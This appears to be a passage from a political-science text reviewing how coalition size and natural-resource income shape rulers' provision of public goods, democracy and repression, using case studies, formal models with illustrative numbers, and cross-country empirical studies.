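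Following one country over time raises a further difficulty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders enlarge their coalitions when they fear an uprising and shrink them when they fear a coup. They found that the estimated risk of such events predicted institutional change at least as well as the events themselves. A ruler who fears an uprising may bring more people into government and build clinics in the same year. Researchers would then attribute the clinics to the larger coalition, even though fear produced both.

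In *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) describe a more direct measure of coalitions, based on data from 1789 to 2020 on the social groups whose withdrawal of support would seriously endanger a regime. Regimes with larger coalitions last longer, and so do regimes with more varied ones, which supports Hanson and Gallagher's view that a coalition's make-up matters as well as its size. The predicted chance of breakdown in the next year is about 10 per cent for a regime that relies on one social group and under 4 per cent for one that relies on ten or more. The brief has no results on public goods.

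### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's winning coalition grew in 1997, when Britain handed the territory to China under a new political system designed by Beijing. The growth had little to do with the Hong Kong government's own fears. Wong estimates that before the handover fewer than 20 people in London had a say in choosing the governor, who needed the support of fewer than 10 of them. By 2012 an Election Committee of 1,200 chose the chief executive, who needed about 600 votes. The coalition (W) had grown many times over while its share of the selectorate (W/S) stayed at about half, so the change offers a rare chance to separate the effect of coalition size from that of the loyalty norm.

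Wong uses Singapore for comparison because its system did not change. He counts its 2.4 million voters as the selectorate and half of them as the coalition. Under the 2003 scoring, Singapore and post-handover Hong Kong both get 0.75 for W, although Hong Kong's leader needs the support of 600 people and Singapore's needs 1.2 million.

Adding up Wong's figures for education, welfare and health gives the following shares of GDP.

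| | 1992–96 | 1997–2001 | 2002–06 | 2007–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 6.2% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| Singapore | 4.8% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 5.6% |

In the first five years after the handover, Hong Kong's spending rose by 2.7 percentage points relative to Singapore's. Wong concludes that the larger coalition produced a lasting shift towards public goods. By 2007–11, however, the relative gain had fallen to 1.1 points. A change of sovereignty alters much besides the number of people who choose the leader, and the Asian financial crisis began the same year.

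The spending levels also fit the theory poorly. A colonial governor who needed the support of fewer than 10 people spent a larger share of GDP on these services than a Singaporean government that supposedly needed the support of 1.2 million. Wong concedes that there is a solid case for counting the ruling party's central committee as the group Singapore's leaders depend on. That count would make the spending levels less puzzling, but it also shows how much estimates of coalition size depend on a researcher's judgement, even in a well-documented country.

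Private goods did not fall as predicted. Corruption ratings, which begin only in 1995, moved similarly in the two places. Wong suggests that private goods may depend more on W/S, which didn't change.

Housing differed from the other services. Hong Kong's first chief executive began an ambitious public housing programme, then abandoned it during the recession, when property developers with seats on the Election Committee opposed it. Housing spending fell from 2.8 per cent of GDP in 1997–2001 to 1.0 per cent ten years later. The chief executive's coalition was much larger than the governor's had been, but it included people who would lose money if the government built cheap homes.

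### Tanzania's districts

National institutions are the same throughout a country, but the number of votes a party needs to win can vary from place to place. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, uses this variation to compare 119 districts after the 2005 election. The ruling party, Chama Cha Mapinduzi (CCM), needed only one more vote than the runner-up to carry a district, so the paper uses the runner-up's vote as the size of the winning coalition there.

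The government gave some districts vouchers for subsidised maize seed, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat as a private good. Doubling the required coalition cut a district's chance of receiving vouchers by about 69 per cent. Among districts that received them, it cut the vouchers' value by about a third. Poverty made no real difference, although the programme was supposed to help farmers in need.

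Larger coalitions were mostly associated with more public goods. Doubling the coalition went with a 57 per cent increase in the share of homes with electricity and with 7 or 8 fewer infant deaths per thousand. A coalition 10 per cent larger went with about 2 per cent more health facilities. Spending on education showed no relationship. The number of votes CCM needed was a much better predictor than its total vote, as the theory implies, because surplus supporters have no bargaining power.

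The vouchers are the best evidence because the government decided who got them. Access to electricity and infant survival change over decades, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had data from only one election and none on earlier conditions. A strong runner-up also means a strong opposition. If opposition parties do well in towns, and these already have power lines and clinics, the same pattern would appear even if coalition size had no effect. The study controls for poverty, maize production and population, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

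### In the laboratory

Bausch (2015) ran an experiment that set how much support leaders needed to stay in office. Leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Those who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods. Those who needed a small one were more likely to pay particular people, and they kept favouring their earlier supporters in later rounds, which large-coalition leaders did not do. Small-coalition leaders also kept more for themselves over time, which suggests that they were narrowing their coalitions once they felt secure.

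Laboratory experiments provide the cleanest evidence that the coalition rule itself changes how leaders behave, because differences in culture, wealth or history between countries can't explain the results. They are also the furthest from real politics. Players can't call out the army, and the public goods in these games reach everyone by design, whereas a government can choose which areas get water pipes.

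### Beyond democracy

Coalition size has some predictive value beyond ordinary democracy scores. Tanzania's vouchers and Bausch's leaders both fit the claim that leaders who need fewer supporters rely more on targeted rewards, and differences in national democracy can't explain either result. The evidence from comparisons across countries is weaker. The newer indicator fits the data somewhat better than its rivals, but no one has cleanly separated the effect of needing many supporters from the effects of the elections and freedoms that usually accompany it. Among autocracies, a low coalition score suggests worse services on average but doesn't reliably predict what a particular ruler will provide. For example, Mao and Deng both governed through a small party elite, but who belonged to that elite mattered a great deal.

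## How does income from natural resources change a ruler's incentives?

Most of selectorate theory concerns how many people a ruler has to share the budget with, but the source of the money also matters. A ruler who lives on taxes loses income when people are too sick, ignorant or frightened to work, while a ruler who lives on oil may lose little. Some scholars therefore expect oil-rich rulers to buy off their people with jobs and welfare, while others expect them to neglect their people.

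### The rentier state

In the early twentieth century, economists used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, where he applied it to states that regularly receive large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. He counted fees for the Suez Canal and oil pipelines as rents, along with oil revenue.

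Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State*, a book he edited with Giacomo Luciani in 1987. Under his definition, foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help generate it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Luciani contrasted "allocation" states, which hand out money from abroad, with "production" states, which have to tax their own economies.

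Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, works out which countries the definition of a rentier state covers. Money that migrant workers send home doesn't count because it goes to their families, not the government. Crop exporters usually don't qualify, because farming employs many people, yields little rent and earns money mostly for private sellers. Many exporters of minerals other than oil do qualify, so Zambia, which exports copper, could be a rentier state like Kuwait.

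A ruler who gets his income from oil can do without most citizens' taxes and work, but he still has to keep control of the oil. Most of the theory is about how he does that.

### How oil might protect a ruler

Ross sorted specialists' explanations for why oil-rich governments stay authoritarian into three mechanisms. He calls the first the rentier effect, which covers the ways a government can use its budget to prevent demands for accountability.

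A ruler with income from natural resources can tax people little or not at all. If taxpayers demand a say in return for their money, as Levi and Tilly would expect, a ruler who doesn't ask for money avoids the demand. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Laurie Brand argued that pressure for representation grew in Jordan in the 1980s, after foreign aid and money from workers abroad had fallen, which seems to be the same effect in reverse.

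John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, was not persuaded, because he saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how governments spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. If he is right, abolishing taxes did little to protect rulers there, because taxes had never given people much influence.

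Governments can also spend oil money on patronage. Researchers have described this in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and in Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule. Authoritarian rulers without oil also use patronage, but usually with much less money.

The rentier effect can also weaken independent groups, such as business associations and civic organisations, that might demand political rights. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed such groups and created others that served the state. Ruth First found no consistent policy against a native business class in Libya, but she argued that the state's own ventures and its links with foreign capital left that class little room to grow.

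Ross's second mechanism is the repression effect. Citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their governments can afford more soldiers and secret police. In the Republic of Congo, the oil boom of the 1990s paid for a larger army and a special presidential guard. The shah of Iran also spent much of his country's oil money on the military, though a revolution overthrew him in 1979.

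An oil state may build a large army for reasons other than repressing the whole population. Oil and minerals often lie in one region, and if an ethnic or religious minority lives there, the government may build up its forces to fight over who owns the resources. Ross lists Nigeria, Indonesia and Angola among the countries where this might apply.

The third mechanism, the modernization effect, doesn't require the ruler to do anything. Many social scientists think that economic growth leads to democracy by changing how people live. Ronald Inglehart emphasised two of these changes. Education makes people better at organising, and specialised work gives them bargaining power and gets them used to thinking for themselves. A country that grows rich from oil may not go through these changes. Inglehart gave Kuwait and Libya as examples of countries where wealth alone had not produced democracy.

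Ross sees the three mechanisms as largely complementary. But the modernization effect is in some tension with spending to buy off the public, because a government that spends its oil money on schools and universities supplies one of the things modernization theorists think leads to democracy. Ross's own later tests found little support for two of his three mechanisms, according to an abstract quoted by Anti-Democracy Agenda (2010), a blog.

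All three mechanisms are meant to explain why people in oil states lack political power. A government can deny people power and still provide health care and schooling, so predicting whether it will provide them requires a further argument.

### Buy them off or neglect them?

Eibl and Hertog describe a sharp conflict between rentier state theory and most formal models of how oil affects a ruler's behaviour. According to rentier state theory, oil leads almost automatically to generous welfare, because the government has the money and welfare keeps people quiet. But Eibl and Hertog point out that rentier theorists say little about how rulers decide to be generous. In most of the formal models, which derive a ruler's behaviour mathematically from his interests, oil leads him to neglect his citizens.

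Eibl and Hertog find two reasons in these models why a ruler with oil might neglect his citizens' health and education. Healthy and educated people produce more and so pay more tax, but the extra tax matters less to him. They are also better able to challenge him.

In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) explain how a ruler can rob nearly everyone and survive. People have to cooperate to remove him, so he can stay in power by preventing them from cooperating. If one group proposes an uprising, he can tax that group harshly and use the money to bribe the others to stay out.

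An example with invented numbers shows how oil income can protect a ruler even if he shares none of it. Suppose the farmers and the traders would each gain 12 from removing him, but can do it only together. If the farmers propose a revolt, he can take at most 8 from them to offer the traders. That is less than 12, so the traders refuse and he falls. With another 5 from oil, he can offer 13, which the traders would accept. The farmers foresee this and never propose a revolt, so he never has to pay the bribe and keeps the oil money.

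In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain why oil might lead a ruler to suppress what they call "coordination goods", such as a free press and the right to assemble. Suppressing these freedoms shrinks the economy, which reduces the revenue of a leader who relies on taxes but does little harm to one who relies on "free resources", such as oil revenue and foreign aid.

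Oil also makes revolt more tempting. A leader with a small coalition keeps much of the oil money and gives most of the rest to her supporters. Ordinary citizens get little of it, but would get much more under a democratic government, so each new oilfield gives them more to gain from a revolution. Where the coalition is large, the leader spends much of the money on public goods, so citizens would gain less from a revolution.

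An oil-rich leader with a small coalition faces people with more reason to rebel, and she loses little by making it harder for them to organise. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's simulations, more oil typically widens both the range of coalition sizes at which leaders face a threat of revolt and the range at which they respond by cutting public goods.

A leader without oil is more likely to respond to pressure by providing more public goods, but she then faces the difficulty of satisfying the public with public goods and a small coalition with private ones. By enlarging the coalition she can make the two groups want more similar things, so she may come to prefer a more democratic system. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give Peru and Bulgaria as examples of countries that became more democratic under such pressure without large amounts of oil or aid. They contrast these countries with Turkmenistan,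 whose president had himself declared president for life in 1999.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict that, without a threat of revolt, more oil will not change these freedoms, whatever the size of the coalition. They also say that public health does little to help people organise. Their argument therefore explains why an oil-rich ruler might close newspapers much better than why he might close clinics.

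### A formal model in which rulers pay

Some formal models do predict that rulers will buy people off. Ali and Elbadawi (2012), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries*, describe an elite that receives a resource rent R and can hand out government jobs. (R stood for the whole budget in the selectorate model, but from here on it means only the rent.) Each of L jobs pays a wage w. If the citizens revolt, they have a probability p of winning the rent, so a revolt is worth pR to them in total. They stay at home if the government's wage bill is at least as large:

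wL ≥ pR.

The elite spends only as much on jobs as people could expect to gain from a revolt. If the rent is 100 and a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the elite spends 30 on jobs and keeps 70. If the rent doubles, spending on jobs doubles too, because a successful revolt would win twice as much.

In this model too, oil makes revolt more tempting, but the ruler responds by paying people. This is partly because Ali and Elbadawi hold constant p, the probability that a revolt succeeds, so the elite has to make people less willing to try one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's leader can lower that probability by suppressing the press and public meetings, and she does so when it is cheaper than paying people.

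Ali and Elbadawi then add a security apparatus that can put down revolts. In this version of their model, the elite relies mainly on government jobs when the rent per person is high, and on repression when it is low. This fits the pattern among Arab oil states that prompted the model. Between 2000 and 2007, the median oil rent in the Gulf monarchies was 11,898 dollars per person a year, more than 20 times the median in the more populous Arab oil states. The Gulf governments spent about 15 times as much per person on wages, and they were less repressive. But formal models disagree about repression as well. In a model by Nurmikko, which Ali and Elbadawi cite, a leader becomes more likely to use the army as his resources grow.

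The two families of theory therefore disagree partly about what the ruler provides. A government salary can make someone less willing to rebel but adds little to their ability to organise. Both predict that a ruler could hand out thousands of such jobs and censor every newspaper. It is harder to predict whether a ruler will provide schools and clinics, because they also affect how much people produce.

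### The stationary bandit

A ruler who has no oil and lives on taxes has a stake in what his people produce. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why by comparing roving bandits with a bandit who settles down. Roving bandits take whatever they find, so people have little reason to invest or produce, and soon there isn't much to steal. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps the others out can take a regular share as tax and leave people a reason to go on working. Olson calls this bandit's stake in their output an encompassing interest.

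*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) presents a mathematical model of a ruler who taxes his country's output. His stake in that output limits how much he takes, because beyond a certain point heavier taxes shrink output so much that he collects less. It also gives him a reason to pay for public goods that raise output.

Suppose he takes a share t of everything people produce, and they produce Y(G) when he spends G on public goods. His income is

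tY(G) − G.

He should go on spending as long as another unit of public goods brings in more than one unit of tax. He stops when

tY′(G) = 1,

where Y′(G) is the extra output from one more unit of public goods.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from McGuire and Olson. Suppose output is 20√G, so that each further unit of public goods adds less than the one before, and the ruler takes half of output. Then Y′(G) is 10/√G, and the condition becomes 5/√G = 1, which gives G = 25. People produce 100. The ruler collects 50, spends 25 of it on public goods and keeps 25, and the people keep the other 50.

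The ruler spends less on public goods than would be best for the country. The best level is G = 100, where another unit of public goods adds just one unit of output. He stops at G = 25 because he receives only half of each gain. A ruling majority in a democracy has a larger stake in the country's output because its members earn incomes as well as control the taxes. McGuire and Olson prove that such a majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat takes. If it earns a large enough share of the country's income, it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods.

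Now give the autocrat an oil rent of 100. His income becomes

tY(G) + R − G.

The rent doesn't depend on G, so the best G is the same as before and the ruler still spends 25. He now has 125 instead of 25, but a school that costs 1 and brings in 2 in tax is still worth building.

This is a problem for the first of the two reasons for neglecting citizens. Outside income makes tax revenue a much smaller part of the ruler's income, but it does not by itself make public goods a worse investment for him.

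Oil income could even increase what a ruler spends. A poor ruler who can't borrow might have only 10 to invest, and oil would let him invest 25. But a ruler who already has 100 may not think another 25 is worth the trouble of running a school system. This plausibly explains some kleptocrats, but it depends on the effort involved, which the equation leaves out.

### What else has to change

Oil reduces public goods only if it changes something besides the size of the ruler's income, such as the share he takes in tax. Suppose he cuts t from 0.5 to 0.1, as rentier state theory suggests he might. He now receives only a tenth of each gain in output, so the same condition gives G = 1, and output falls to 20. People keep 18 after tax instead of 50, so the tax cut leaves them much poorer unless the ruler gives them some of the oil money.

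The tax cut also reduces the ruler's income by 24. Without oil, he would lose nearly all his income. With an oil rent of 100, the cut might be worth it if lower taxes reduced his chance of losing the oil by more than 24 percentage points.

Oil could also change the political risk of investing in people. Suppose that each unit of public goods raises the chance that educated, healthy citizens unseat the ruler by h, and that he then loses the oil. He now maximises

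tY(G) + R(1 − hG) − G,

which gives the condition

tY′(G) = 1 + hR.

Each unit of public goods now costs the ruler its price plus the extra risk to his rent. With the tax share back at 0.5, h at 0.01 and a rent of 100, the right-hand side is 2, so G falls to 6.25 and output halves to 50. If the rent were 1,000, G would be only about 0.2, because the ruler has much more to lose. In this second reason for neglect, a larger rent itself lowers G, as it was supposed to in the first.

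A ruler without oil can also fear educated citizens, because he can lose his tax revenue if he is unseated, but oil makes this fear stronger. If a ruler would lose his taxes as well as his rent when unseated, he spends about 11 on public goods without oil and under 5 with it.

A ruler's spending also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Olson's argument is about a secure autocrat, and schools take years to yield returns. A ruler who sees only an even chance of still being in power by then has in effect half the stake, and would spend 6.25 instead of 25. Oil might help him stay in power longer, or it might attract rivals who want it for themselves. Lower productivity would also reduce his spending, because he would gain less from each healthy or educated person, but the oil rent in the illustration leaves productivity unchanged.

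So far, h has been positive, meaning that public goods make the ruler less safe. Rentier state theorists assume the opposite, that welfare makes people less likely to rebel. Suppose the ruler has a 60 per cent chance of keeping his rent of 100 if he provides no public goods, and each unit of public goods raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points. He then spends about 39 on public goods, much more than he would without oil.

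| Ruler's situation | Spending on public goods | Output | People keep after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes only | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Taxes and oil | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Oil, with the tax share cut to 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Oil, and public goods make revolt more dangerous | 6.25 | 50 | 25 |
| Oil, and public goods make revolt less dangerous | 39 | 125 | 62.5 |

All but the first two rows extend McGuire and Olson's argument for illustration, and the exact figures depend on invented numbers. But they show that the two families of theory can agree about what the ruler wants and how much oil he has, and still predict opposite policies. In both of the last two rows he wants to keep the oil, and his policy depends only on whether looking after people makes that easier or harder.

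The effect of resource income probably differs from one public good to another. A free press makes it easier to organise a revolt, while a clinic mostly removes a reason for one. Schools could do either. According to modernization theory, they produce citizens who can organise, but Eibl and Hertog cite research showing that governments have also used schooling to make people compliant. A ruler with plenty of oil might therefore pay for clinics, control what school textbooks say and close the newspapers.

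## Do resource-rich governments provide less and repress more?

A ruler with oil may pay for clinics while closing newspapers, so no single measure will show how he treats people. Researchers have mostly compared countries on how democratic they are, how healthy and educated their people are, and how often the state kills, tortures or imprisons people. They have studied democracy far more than the other two outcomes.

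### Democracy

In the 2001 article that set out his three mechanisms, Ross also tested whether oil-rich countries are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP, and democracy by Polity's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. He estimated how well oil exports predicted a country's democracy score five years later, holding constant its earlier score, income per person, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

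A one-standard-deviation rise in oil exports went with a fall of about half a point in the democracy score. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, as rentier state theory would predict. When Ross added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and sales, oil's estimated effect shrank by 17 per cent. Low taxes may therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not most of it.

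New oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries in Ross's data were more democratic, so he calculated the combined effect on democracy. He imagined a country of 20 million people that begins to export 10 billion dollars of oil a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points in five years if income was 800 dollars per person before the discovery, but by only 0.16 points if income was 8,000 dollars.

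Most of this evidence comes from comparing one country with another. Kuwait differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil, and a handful of control variables can't capture them all. Researchers often address this with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he added them.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed that problem in a 2011 study. They collected data going back to 1800 and used fixed effects to compare each country with itself over time. In their main model, which covered 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with more democracy. They also looked separately at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in 8 of them and in the same direction in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and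 Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

### Who kept the profits?

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, used Haber and Menaldo's own data to argue that the curse is real but recent.

They first objected that nobody can tell what oil did to a country by looking only at countries with oil. Many of the 53 became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster. In the same way, a drug may have harmed a patient who gets better after taking it, if untreated patients get better sooner.

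They also argued that most of the two centuries of data could not reveal a curse. Before 1918, no country produced even 100 dollars of oil per inhabitant (in 2007 dollars), and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies, sometimes called the Seven Sisters, kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then nearly every oil exporter in the developing world seized the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that these seizures raised the governments' share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

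This matters for the theory, because an oilfield doesn't free a ruler from needing taxpayers if the profits go to London or New York. Consistent with this, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, the other countries were five times as likely as the oil producers to become democratic.

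Andersen and Ross then reran Haber and Menaldo's model, still with fixed effects, but let the effect of oil change at some date between 1976 and 1990. When they dated the change to 1982 or later, oil had a significant negative effect on democracy after it. The size of the effect varies widely with the date and the model. In their preferred version, an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because the model averages autocracies, which oil helps to preserve, with democracies, which it doesn't seem to affect.

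Because this result depends on a date, something else that happened at about that time could explain it. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove the nationalisations were responsible. Democratisation spread through much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s, and they argue that oil money helped rulers withstand it. Oil may therefore have kept in power rulers who would otherwise have fallen, without making any country less democratic than before.

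### Imaginary twins

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, estimated a separate effect for each of 12 countries. They used the synthetic control method, which compares a country with a weighted average of other countries, using the weights that best match its past. Cameroon's weighted average, for example, is 37 per cent Nepal, 30 per cent Paraguay and 16 per cent Tanzania, with smaller shares of Benin, Uruguay and Niger. They made each comparison after the peak of the country's oil discoveries, when new finds begin to decline. They chose the peak because it depends more on geology than on politics.

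On average, the countries ended up 8 per cent less democratic than their twins. About 25 years after its discoveries peaked, Cameroon scored −4 on Polity's scale from −10 to 10, while its twin scored 5. Chad, the Republic of Congo, Sudan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan also ended up less democratic than their twins. India and Colombia, which were already very democratic when their discoveries peaked, showed no significant effect. Gabon ended up more democratic than its twin, but Masi and Ricciuti attribute that to the strikes and demonstrations that forced its president to allow opposition parties in 1990.

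Some of the twins are less convincing than others. Brazil's is 83 per cent Portugal, where a dictatorship fell in 1974 for reasons unrelated to Brazilian oil. When Masi and Ricciuti leave Portugal out, Brazil's apparent loss turns into a gain. More than a third of Vietnam's twin is Bulgaria, whose Communist government collapsed with the rest of the Soviet bloc. Vietnam's Communist government survived, but so did the one in Laos, which has almost no oil industry. The peak of discoveries is also a strange event to study, since it comes well after a country first finds oil. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers tighten control at that point because they expect less oil in future, which isn't quite the mechanism rentier theorists propose.

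### A narrower curse

Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy. The association was too large to dismiss, but it varied considerably between regions and between countries with different institutions. Pooling results can't remove flaws that the studies share. For instance, nearly all of them dropped countries and years with missing data, which tends to leave out less democratic governments.

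Ross (2015) argues in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that dictatorship tends to reduce a country's recorded oil wealth, which would count against the explanation that dictators cause the wealth by pumping oil faster than elected governments do. Oil companies avoid badly governed countries, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing or former Soviet countries. Without a resource curse, dictatorships should therefore have less recorded oil wealth than democracies. Ross also notes that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

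Some researchers still dispute the resource curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil rents on three measures of democracy. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that the curse may exist only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped make them industrial powers, and oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades.

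These examples are stronger evidence against the claim that oil undermines democracy everywhere than against the claim that it helps dictators last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find no consensus that a general political resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that abundant oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross's review of the research similarly finds that most studies show oil strengthening autocracies, while results for democracies conflict. A ruler who already holds power without elections can use oil money to keep it, but the money does not reliably protect a ruler whom voters can remove.

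### Worse than whom?

Early research on health and education in resource-rich countries was mostly discouraging. In a well-known 2001 article, the economist Thorvaldur Gylfason found that countries with more of their wealth in natural resources sent fewer children to secondary school and spent a smaller share of national income on education. Other researchers have often reported that people in oil states are less healthy or less educated than expected for the country's income.

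The political scientists Michael Herb and Jack Paine have objected to this last kind of comparison. Oil raises a country's income, so a researcher who controls for income compares an oil state with countries that are equally rich without oil. But the oil state would probably have been much poorer without its oil.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that in countries without oil, people get 3 years of schooling plus half a year for every 1,000 dollars of income per person. Then one poor country finds oil worth 8,000 dollars per person a year.

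| | Income per person | Years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| The country before it finds oil | $2,000 | 4 |
| The same country with oil | $10,000 | 6 |
| A country equally rich without oil | $10,000 | 8 |

Suppose oil income has raised average schooling in a country from 4 years to 6, while countries with similar incomes but no oil average 8. A regression that controls for income compares the 6 years with the 8, so its estimate is that oil has reduced schooling by 2 years, even though oil has actually raised it by 2.

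In symbols, let E be years of schooling, Y income and O oil income, both in thousands of dollars per person. The regression estimates

E = a + bY + cO.

In the example b is 0.5 and c is −0.25, so oil looks harmful. But oil also raises income. If Y₀ is what income would have been without it, then Y = Y₀ + O, and

E = a + bY₀ + (b + c)O.

The full effect of oil is b + c, which is +0.25 for each 1,000 dollars, or 2 years in all. In the dispute over selectorate theory, Clarke and Stone rightly complained that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had added the effect of democracy to the effect of coalition size. Adding b and c is appropriate here because oil produced the extra income.

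The autocrat in the last section illustrates the same problem. He spent 25 on public goods with or without an oil rent of 100, but the rent raised his country's income from 100 to 200. If his country had no oil but its people were productive enough to earn 200, a ruler with the same tax share would have spent 50. Someone who compared the two cases would conclude that oil had halved spending on public goods, when it had not changed it.

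Leaving income out of the regression isn't a good solution either. Countries that were already rich before they found oil would have had good schools anyway, and the estimate would wrongly include those schools as an effect of oil. It is better to control for a country's income before the discovery, or to follow the country from before the discovery to long afterwards.

In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), Brock Smith used fixed effects to study countries that had not been rich in resources and made major discoveries after 1950. Their GDP per person rose once extraction began, and the gain lasted. Education improved and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions got worse. Smith also checked these outcomes with synthetic controls.

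Duodu (2025), in *Where Do Oil Windfalls Reach?*, used a grid of small areas covering 195 countries from 1989 to 2014 to compare areas with petroleum to areas without it in the same country. During the oil boom of 1998 to 2008, the petroleum areas became about 8 per cent brighter at night. Researchers use night-time light as a rough sign of economic activity. The increase shows that some of the boom reached the areas with oil, but the government need not have caused it.

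Smith's results have a similar limitation. They show that people were better off in these respects than they would probably have been without the discovery, but not that their rulers became more generous. A family with more money can buy better food and medicine, so infant mortality might fall even under a ruler who builds no clinics. Studies of how local governments spend windfalls give more direct evidence of rulers' decisions.

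Controlling for income is useful for testing whether people in an oil state get as much as the country could afford. The government in the example had enough income for 8 years of schooling, but its people got only 6. One would expect such a shortfall if oil weakens a ruler's reasons to invest in people, but it could also occur because income rose so quickly. Oil can multiply a country's income within a decade, while training teachers takes longer and most adults have already left school.

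The usual negative results are compatible with oil being good for people's health and education. They show at most that oil states achieve less than other countries with as much money. Any average would also combine countries as different as Oman and Equatorial Guinea, so it is little help in predicting what a particular ruler will do.

The same objection applies to studies of democracy, but their finding holds up better. Ross accounted for the extra income in 2001 and still found a loss of democracy, though a small one for richer countries. Masi and Ricciuti matched countries on their income before the peak of discoveries. Smith found that democracy got worse in the same countries where education got better.

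### The price of repression

Governments with oil might also use more violence. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that repression reduces the revenue of a ruler who depends on taxes. People who are dead or in prison pay no tax. Those who see what happened to them may become less willing to pay, since what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance depends on people thinking that the government treats them fairly. A ruler who depends on oil loses little revenue in either case, so he has less financial reason to avoid violence. His violence may still provoke a revolt later.

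DeMeritt and Young tested this on 141 states from 1977 to 1999. They used an index of killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state, reversed so that 0 means the least abuse and 8 the most. They counted a country as a fuel exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export revenue, and separately measured its oil and gas rents per person. They held constant democracy, income, population, war, violent dissent, mountainous terrain, the ruler's job security and the previous year's level of abuse.

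The table gives the predicted change in the chance of each score, in percentage points, for a country that is typical in other respects.

| Abuse score | Fuel exporter instead of non-exporter | Highest oil and gas rents per person instead of lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −5.8 | −20.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
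| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 | +0.1 | +3.7 |

A fuel exporter is about 10 percentage points more likely than a non-exporter to score 4 or above. This moderate effect is nearly all a shift from mild to moderate abuse, and the chance of the worst score hardly changes.

The figures for rents are much larger, with a rise of about 41 percentage points in the chance of scoring 5 or above, but they are for a hypothetical country with the highest rents per person in the data and an average income. No such country could exist, because the rents would make it rich. The real countries with the highest rents per person include small Gulf monarchies, which Ali and Elbadawi found to be less repressive than the more populous Arab oil states.

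DeMeritt and Young suggest that oil has its largest effects near the middle of the scale because rulers avoid extreme violence, which would provoke more resistance later. That may be true, but their statistical model would tend to produce this pattern anyway. In the model, oil moves every country the same distance along an underlying scale of abuse. Most changes in score will therefore occur around the scores that countries typically have, and few countries have a score near 8.

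### Other explanations

Repression could affect whether a country counts as a fuel exporter, though not how much oil it has in the ground. If conflict or bad government has made a country poor, its other industries may export little, so fuel makes up more of its exports. Poor countries also consume less of their own fuel and export more of it. Ross gives the example of the United States, which produced more oil per person than Nigeria but used all of it at home. Poverty could therefore make a country both repressive and dependent on fuel exports.

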